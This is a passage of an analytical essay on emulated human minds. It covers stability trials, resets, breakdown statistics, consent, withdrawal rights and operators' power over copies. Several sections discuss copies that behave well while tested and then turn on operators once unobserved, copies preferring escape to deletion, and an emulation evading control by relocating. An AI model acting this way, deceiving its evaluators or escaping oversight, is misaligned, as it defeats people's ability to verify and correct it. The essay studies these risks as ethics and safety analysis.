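The commenter's objection matters most for emulations, because an emulation would have no ageing cells unless its builders chose to model them. Human evidence can't settle the dispute, since everyone with eighty years of experience also has an eighty-year-old brain. Very old emulations might simply be wise if Hanson is wrong, but if he is right, they might stay calm and loyal yet cope badly when their instructions or circumstances changed.

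### Trying out copies and keeping the steadiest

Supporters of emulation don't have to rely on these loose comparisons, because they could test copies in ways that no army or space agency has ever been able to test a person. Shulman proposes putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly, to give operators a clear picture of their loyalties. The operators would use the best performers as the starting point for the next round. To stop a copy's values from drifting, they would delete it after a limited time and start a fresh one from the saved state. Salamon likewise suggested saving an emulation at its peak and rebooting it whenever it began to feel different.

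Trial runs would also help later copies prepare, much as other activists' stories prepared some of the people tortured in Turkey. Hanson expects emulations to watch the lives of older copies doing the same job.

Selection works best when the candidates differ. Trials of copies from many volunteers could show which volunteer has the steadiest temperament. Copies from a single scan start out identical, so one that lasts longer than the rest may only have had an easier time, or it may have learned a way to cope that is worth saving. Operators could find out which by starting new copies from both the longer-lasting copy and the original scan, giving them the same work, and seeing which group did better.

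Altered copies are harder to judge. Shulman expects most experimental changes to an emulation's software to leave it impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Suppose ten of 1,000 altered versions are steady. A test that passed all ten and 5 percent of the other 990 would pass about 60 versions, about 50 of them unsteady. More testing would reduce the number of unsteady versions that pass, unless some had become good at passing tests.

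The subjects may also guess that they are being tested. Hanson thinks that emulations in unusual situations would suspect they were in a simulation, and that this suspicion would make them especially loyal and reliable. That would help while the suspicion lasted. Bradley and Saad compare Emma to a prisoner who behaves well to get out. A copy with that motive could pass every trial and then turn on its operators once it was sure nobody was testing it.

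### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of breaking down in any subjective year. Its chance of lasting ten subjective years is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so about 96 of 1,000 copies would break down in that time. About 634 would break down within a subjective century, which would take just over five weeks at a thousand times normal speed.

Suppose operators don't know the risk, run 300 independent trials of one subjective year each, and see no breakdowns. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent (0.99 to the power of 300). The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is therefore about 1 percent a year. With no breakdowns, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. At the early running costs estimated in djbinder's memo, 300 subjective years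 would cost about $21 billion.

The bound applies only to the first year and the conditions the operators tested. A copy's second year could be worse, as could a first year under a cruel supervisor. The table compares the constant 1 percent risk with a risk that starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every year. The last column shows what happens to the second risk if operators reset each copy at the end of every year, assuming the reset fully returns its risk to the first-year level.

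| Subjective years | Breakdowns per 1,000 copies, constant 1% risk | Breakdowns, risk doubling yearly | Breakdowns, risk doubling yearly but with yearly resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 49 | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 96 | 722 | 10 |

With the doubling risk, 300 one-year trials would have about a 74 percent chance of showing no breakdowns, so the operators would probably approve a mind that usually breaks down within ten years.

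The last column shows why Shulman and Salamon's proposal is attractive. If breakdowns come from accumulated strain, resets could prevent nearly all of them. But if they come from sudden shocks that are equally likely in any year, resets would make no difference, and about 96 copies would still break down.

Resets would also erase whatever the copy had learned. Hanson estimates that using copies that last only a working day would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but would sacrifice this learning. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he objects that copies adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, so an organisation that kept returning to a single saved version would innovate much less. A project that wanted new research from its emulations might have to reset them less often and accept more strain.

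### Copies that fail together

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, like coin tosses, but trials on copies of one mind might not be. A computer that runs the same program from the same state, with the same inputs and no random element, produces the same result every time. Three hundred such runs amount to one trial, and one trial without a breakdown leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the chance of a breakdown.

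People with amnesia give a hint of this, since they often ask the same question over and over, as *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus* notes. Neyman thought his sedated hour had mostly answered his question about how deterministic he was, meaning how consistently he would do the same thing in the same situation. *Some Experiments I’d Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic*, a forum post written in response, proposed giving people on a memory-blocking drug the same IQ questions every few minutes. Commenters objected that the drug would dull the subjects' minds, and that people with amnesia can still improve at skills with practice. Resetting an emulation would avoid both problems, because it would restore exactly the same state without a drug.

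Operators could learn more by varying each trial's tasks, colleagues and bad news. But the copies would still share one person's temperament and memories, along with any errors in the model. If the operators left out the one kind of news this person cannot bear, all 300 copies could pass and later fail for the same reason.

Suppose 1,000 copies have an average breakdown risk of 1 percent a year. If they fail independently, about ten break down in a typical year, and the other 990 can cover for them while the operators look for the cause. If they share every weakness and meet the same conditions, there is a 99 percent chance each year that none breaks down and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten a year in both cases, but in the second the operators could go decades without a warning and then lose the whole workforce at once.

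Copies might fail together because they make the same decision rather than because they develop the same illness. If every copy of MMAcevedo learned the true date on the same morning, each might stop work without consulting the others. Copies would also supervise one another poorly, since an excuse that convinced one would tend to convince the rest.

Operators could reduce the danger by scanning several people. If they made 200 copies of each of five people, a weakness unique to one person would disable a fifth of the workforce, and copies of the other four could check that group's work. Scanning several people would not protect against a fault in the software that all the copies ran on, or against a condition that no human mind can stand.

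### What trials and resets cost the copies

Trials find an emulation's breaking point by making some copies break down. If operators ran 1,000 copies for ten years at the 1 percent annual risk, they would get a good estimate of that risk, but about 96 sentient minds would break down. Tests of how copies respond to betrayal and bereavement would hurt even those that passed. Bradley and Saad think such suffering would probably wrong Emma, because OpenMind could avoid nearly all of it and inflicts it mainly for other people's benefit.

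Deleting the failed copies would end their suffering, but Bradley and Saad argue that it would usually also be a serious wrong. They reject self-defence as a justification, partly because OpenMind chose to create the danger and partly because it deletes many copies that pose no threat. The company could say that a damaged copy is better off deleted, but then it would be admitting how badly it had treated the copy. If it stored failed copies instead, it might at least be able to repair them later.

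Resetting a copy raises the same problem less obviously. For people who care mainly about psychological similarity, Shulman compares a reset to waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. That comparison fits a reset after one evening, but a reset after ten years would erase a personality shaped by a decade of experience. The copy facing it might reasonably think that it was about to die and be replaced by a younger version of itself. If an operator reset a copy at the end of every subjective day for ten subjective years, this would amount to 3,650 deaths if a person does not survive such a reset, or 3,650 forgotten days on Hanson's view.

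The copy's own opinion affects safety whichever view is correct. Shulman expects emulations that care about their individual survival to prefer escape to deletion, so a method for keeping them stable could give them a motive to rebel. He proposes choosing people who would sacrifice themselves willingly. Hanson suspects that such devotion would make a mind somewhat less agile. Salamon accepted that moral objections might rule out careful testing and retesting altogether, and joked that Big Brother could use reboots to keep people's goals as he wanted them.

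Before each reset, operators could ask the copy whether it still agreed to being reset. They would have to record the answers, because the next copy would not remember a refusal.

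## What protected people, and what an emulation would keep

Consent is one of eight protections that recur in the human cases. Many of the steadier people had it, and asking copies for their agreement would give it to them too. The table shows who had each one, how good the evidence for it is, and what would happen to it after a scan.

| Protection | Who had it | Evidence that it helps | In an emulation |
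|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Vietnam aviators, Antarctic and simulated space crews | Some for excluding people who are ill, little for picking out the steadiest | Kept, if the model is faithful |
| Preparation | Turkish activists, Vietnam aviators | Moderate, but hard to separate from purpose | Kept as memories, though the first volunteer would have little to prepare with |
| Purpose | Turkish activists, willing recruits, Soviet engineers in wartime | Moderate for distress after torture, weaker elsewhere | Kept at first, but operators could destroy it |
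| Comrades | Prisoners in Hanoi, close-knit combat units, Mars-500 crew | Fairly strong for soldiers | Lost unless operators supply colleagues |
| Rest | British infantry in Italy, doctors on shorter weeks | Fairly strong for doctors' alertness, weaker for soldiers | Operators must supply it |
| An end in sight | Antarctic and simulated space crews | Weak, with no comparison of similar crews | Operators must supply it |
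| A working body | Nearly everyone except locked-in patients | Good evidence that people can do without movement, none that they can do without bodily signals | Lost unless builders supply a virtual one |
| Consent | Isolation volunteers, Antarctic and simulated space crews | Weak, because volunteers differ from others in many ways | The memory of agreeing is kept, but operators must supply a way out |

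Of these protections, only the original person's temperament would carry over in a faithful scan with no further work. Preparation and purpose would survive as memories and beliefs, which later events could overturn. The other five, including comrades and rest, which have some of the best evidence, depend largely on the people who build and run the emulation. A project that focused mainly on finding a hardy person would rely on a protection with weaker evidence.

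The people in these cases also had several protections at once. The Hanoi prisoners had flight training, a code of conduct and one another, so nobody knows how they would have done without one of the three. Operators of emulations could test this by running copies that each lacked one protection, but some of those copies would suffer as a result.

### Whom to scan first

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a three-stage selection process. The project would first advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. It would then give them long and slightly tedious tests, so that half-hearted applicants dropped out. Those who remained would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The project would reject people with brain injuries, certain mental disorders or convictions for violent crime, as well as its own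 staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

The live-in stage has the most support from the human cases, because people's behaviour in Mars-500 and the army's dark cubicles revealed problems they did not always report. The tedious tests also make sense if monotony is likely to be a large part of an emulation's hardship. Since older prisoners of war had better mental health afterwards, a project might prefer candidates well above the minimum age.

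Some of the other criteria conflict. Feygin and colleagues want someone passive and averse to conflict who also cares about social justice. But people with a strong sense of justice may refuse orders, as the draft resisters at Heart Mountain did, and passive people may obey whoever is in charge. They also recommend someone with experience of AI research, preferably scanned together with a team of AI safety researchers in case one emulation goes wrong. But many of the best-qualified people would probably already be working on the project, and the rule against choosing staff would exclude them.

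Hanson assumes that the emulation economy would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people, but Caplan expects owners to fill that group with "humble workaholics" who have little personal life and would serve without complaint. He adds that selecting for docility would keep emulations from seriously threatening humanity.

An owner who cared only about output might well choose such people. But a thief could use a docile emulation just as easily, and Gizmodo, reporting on Anders Sandberg's concerns, warns that people could copy digital minds illegally. Caplan's prediction also fits poorly with his claim that owners would drive emulations with threats of pain. People content to serve need few threats, though he could reply that threats would get even more work out of them.

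### Endurance and silence about distress

A worker who doesn't complain may still be suffering. People who endure a lot may say little about it, like the former prisoners of war who had learned to suppress their feelings and the Rangers whose fear appeared as physical symptoms.

These cases don't prove that hardiness makes people report less distress, since camps and tough units may discourage anyone from complaining. But a project that selects people by what they say about themselves will favour those who hide distress, whatever their reason. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 20 would stay untroubled as emulations. If a quarter of the other 80 hide their distress in trials, a project that accepts everyone who reports none will accept 40 people. Half of those 40 will be hiding distress, compared with a fifth of all applicants.

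Feygin and colleagues offer a partial remedy by looking for people who notice how they feel and can communicate it. An emulation of such a person would probably complain more than Caplan's workaholic, so the remedy works only if its operators want to hear the complaints, and they might not. Bradley and Saad point out that their fictional company, OpenMind, has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, but not necessarily suffering itself. It would have reason to give Emma a "selfless and Stakhanovite mentality", a reference to Stakhanov, the Soviet miner whom propaganda celebrated for vastly exceeding his quota.

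Enthusiasm before the scan is also a poor guide, because a faithful copy can change its mind. If the original would have become disillusioned after a year of such a life, the copy should too. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for emulation would by definition go on expressing enthusiasm, but that is true by definition only when the emulation starts.

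### An agreement that the copy remembers making

Suppose a woman signs a contract to work for ten years as an emulation, and after three years the emulation wants to stop. Feygin and colleagues ask whether the emulation would be legally responsible for a contract "that it had no part in signing". The emulation might believe it did take part, since it would remember reading the terms and signing.

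Medical ethics has a similar problem with advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. *Descendants and Advance Directives* discusses an objection first made by Rebecca Dresser, called the someone-else problem or the slavery argument. The objection is that if an illness changes patients so much that they are no longer the same people, the directive lets one person control another's life. Emulation strengthens this objection because a thousand copies with separate experiences cannot all be the same person, and some supporters of emulation in the biostasis survey hold that each branch is a distinct person from the start.

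Even if the copy is the same person, its earlier agreement may not justify forcing it to continue. Ulysses contracts raise a similar problem, because in them patients ask doctors in advance to override their later refusal of treatment. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, reject such contracts for patients with this condition, which brings intense crises and impulses to self-harm. They argue that these patients can usually still make decisions in a crisis, and that compulsory care may not help them. In their view, a patient's earlier agreement cannot make up for either problem.

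The case for holding a copy to its contract is even weaker, because a Ulysses contract is meant to benefit the patient, while the copy's contract would mainly benefit the people who want its work. A copy that can still understand its situation and reason about it should be free to refuse the work. Its memory of agreeing may give it a moral reason to keep its word, but that does not entitle its operators to force it.

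An advance agreement is more useful for times when the copy is too ill to decide. The original could ask operators to pause any copy that became manic, even if the copy objected. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a similar model for patients, in which doctors can enforce the agreement only after assessing whether the patient can make decisions about treatment. The Netherlands has had a law on such agreements since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few patients complete one. An emulation would need an assessor from outside the project, because operators who lose money when a copy refuses to work will be tempted to call the refusal a symptom.

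If the agreement did not cover the situation, someone would have to decide for the ill copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a legal standard called substituted judgment, under which the decision-maker tries to work out what the patient would want if still able to decide. An emulation's operators could ask a healthy copy from the same scan, whose answer would be useful evidence unless the two copies had led very different lives since. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that following a directive no longer serves patients' autonomy once they have lost the values behind it. On that view, the healthy copy's wishes would count for less if the ill copy had permanently stopped caring about the same things.

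Bradley and Saad also describe what they call a start-up problem. OpenMind could shape Emma until she consented to her treatment, but she could not have consented to the shaping beforehand. A faithful copy of one volunteer largely avoids this problem, because the volunteer can consent before the scan, and nobody has engineered the volunteer's values. The problem returns if operators later adjust the copy to make it more willing.

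### Agreeing to something nobody has experienced

Consent is supposed to be informed, but no one could tell the first volunteer what being an emulation is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this kind of choice in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you could become a vampire, and all your friends have already done so and love it. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and your friends' advice is of limited use because they now have vampires' preferences.

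Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, such as the taste of durian, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Having a first child may do both, and so would becoming an emulation. In such cases, people cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the one they would like best. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* calls this "the argument from radical ignorance". Paul suggests that people choose instead based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

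Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, thinks some people can still give informed consent. He considers patients with severe depression who are offered psychedelic therapy. They can't imagine the experience, but they know their present state is bad, and they can learn from research roughly how likely the treatment is to help or harm them, and how much. In one pooled analysis, 57 percent of patients responded to treatment. In one group of 250 participants, 0.9 percent had negative symptoms afterwards. Villiger argues that patients can rely on such figures instead of imagining the experience.

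The first volunteer for emulation would have no such figures. Villiger says that many participants in the early psychedelic trials probably couldn't have chosen on this basis either, because the evidence did not yet exist. His argument also requires a present life bad enough to justify the risk, which a healthy volunteer would not have. Someone with a terminal illness might meet that condition, and would lose less if the scan destroyed the brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens the scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. But a dying volunteer's copy could have far more to lose than the volunteer, since a bad life as an emulation might last for centuries.

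A ban on volunteering would be too strict. Dresser raises a similar problem about a woman called Margo, who signs an advance directive without knowing how pleasant her life with dementia will be. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that it is paternalistic to disregard Margo's for that reason. This is a good reason to let an informed adult volunteer, but a much weaker reason to make the copy continue after it learns what the life is like.

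Operators could reduce the ignorance by asking for consent in stages. Villiger notes that people who start a relationship or psychotherapy can reconsider after each step, whereas a psychedelic session may change them all at once. The scan would be a single irreversible step, but operators could then run the first copy for a subjective hour and ask whether it wanted a day, then a week. Later volunteers could read its reports, but they should be as wary of them as of the vampires' advice, because a contented copy may have come to value different things, and its operators might have chosen which reports to release.

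### Every copy and every use

A person who agrees to one emulation of themselves has not obviously agreed to a thousand. Research on human tissue has a similar problem. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) explains that scientists can grow certain stem cells indefinitely, send them around the world and make many other products from them, which makes it hard for donors to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues mention that donors to the Human Genome Project could not remove their DNA sequences from the public database.

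Unlike stem cells, every copy of a person has an opinion about how it is used. A freshly started copy's answer about a new use would be a good guide to what others in the same state would say, but after the copies had spent a year doing different work with different colleagues, operators would have to ask each one separately. Even good evidence that a copy would agree doesn't replace its consent, just as someone who knows a friend would happily lend a car should still ask before taking it.

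Resets would let dishonest operators ask until they got the answer they wanted. Suppose a copy's answer depends on its mood and how the operators describe the job, and it has a 30 percent chance of accepting a dull one. If they reset it after each refusal and try a slightly different approach, the chance of at least one yes in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. They could raise the chance further by starting the copy in a state that makes it more likely to agree. For many office tasks, OpenMind finds Emma most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. An outsider judging whether a copy had really consented would need to know how many times it had refused.

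### What withdrawal would mean

*The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2021) notes that consent forms usually promise participants that they can leave a study at any time without penalty. The Declaration of Helsinki, a code of ethics for medical research, also requires researchers to tell participants about this right. Eric Chwang argues that people can sometimes give it up. He mentions a proposal that people who join trials of animal-to-human transplants should not be allowed to withdraw from lifelong surveillance. The usual reason for such surveillance is that an animal infection could spread to other people.

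The transplant proposal suggests a reasonable limit on what an emulation must accept after it withdraws. A transplant recipient might have to accept blood tests for life, but nobody would make them work for the hospital. Likewise, an emulation that could harm others might have to accept some monitoring, but it would not have to continue its job.

A person who quits a study can go home, but an emulation would need somewhere to go. Deleting it would be the heaviest possible penalty for quitting. If it were retired instead, someone would have to pay its running costs, which would be very high for an early emulation. Pausing it would be far cheaper. Operators could pause it as soon as it asked to quit, then restart it briefly in comfortable surroundings to see whether it had changed its mind, as quite a few soldiers in the army's isolation study did right after asking to leave.

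Donors who are still alive might also regret their choice, and Feygin and colleagues worry that ethical rules could then forbid anyone to turn the emulation off. If the emulation is a person, the donor's regret can justify making no more copies, but not ending one that wants to live. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and that ethics might forbid switching them off. Donors should know before the scan that their decision could become irreversible.

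### Power over an emulation

Every right described so far depends on someone with access to the computer respecting it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) is mainly about this dependence. It adapts a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish that only the second can provide, and the second is free to withhold it. An emulation would fit this definition almost perfectly, since it would need computing power, senses and company, and one operator might control all three. It would be as dependent as a small child despite having an adult's abilities, possibly for its whole existence.

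Chomanski thinks that whether it is right to create such a being depends mostly on how other people can be expected to treat it. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a shot at a decent human life. If Balthasar accepts, the genie will also implant a device that lets him change the person's mood and character or kill them. Accepting would be permissible if everyone always acted justly, but wrong if people were cruel. Real people are in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions give them good reasons not to abuse the device.

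Chomanski doubts that a single official protector would work, because regulators have their own interests and often lack the knowledge they need. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being, and says there is little solid evidence on how well research ethics boards protect people. Sandberg has suggested that emulations should own the hardware they run on, but Chomanski replies that ordinary, fallible people would still have to enforce that ownership.

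Chomanski prefers competition. Emulations could use their earnings to pay protection agencies, and switch if one served them badly. They might also choose which country's laws applied to them. Each extra option would make an emulation less dependent on any one supplier. The volunteer could sign with an agency before the scan, though Chomanski thinks this would work only if the emulation counts as the same person as the volunteer.

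This plan has the same weakness he finds in the others, because fallible people would run the agencies too. He offers no evidence that competing agencies would do better, and admits that the plan is only a sketch. Emulations earning the near-subsistence wages Hanson describes could afford little protection, and one that was psychotic or unable to speak could not choose an agency. Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. The same rule could help human emulations too ill to complain.

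Changing hosts would also require the old host to hand over the emulation without secretly keeping a copy. Chomanski answers that secret projects would need many staff and a lot of resources, and that agencies looking for customers would try to find these projects, perhaps by tracking electricity use. Such a search might expose a large workforce of hidden copies, but a single copy running slowly would be much harder to detect.

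Stronger protections could also make a dangerous emulation harder to stop. For example, a resentful emulation that was free to move to another country at any time could take its skills with it. One compromise would let operators pause an emulation in an emergency but require an outside body to approve any deletion, reset or change to its mind. The operators could then deal with an immediate danger without having complete power over the emulation.

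If Chomanski is right, choosing a steady person to emulate cannot replace such arrangements. The contrast between Tule Lake and the other Japanese American camps likewise suggests that loyalty depends partly on how the people in charge behave. Anyone judging whether an emulation will stay loyal would need to know who controls when it rests, whom it spends time with and how long it serves, and who could overrule them.
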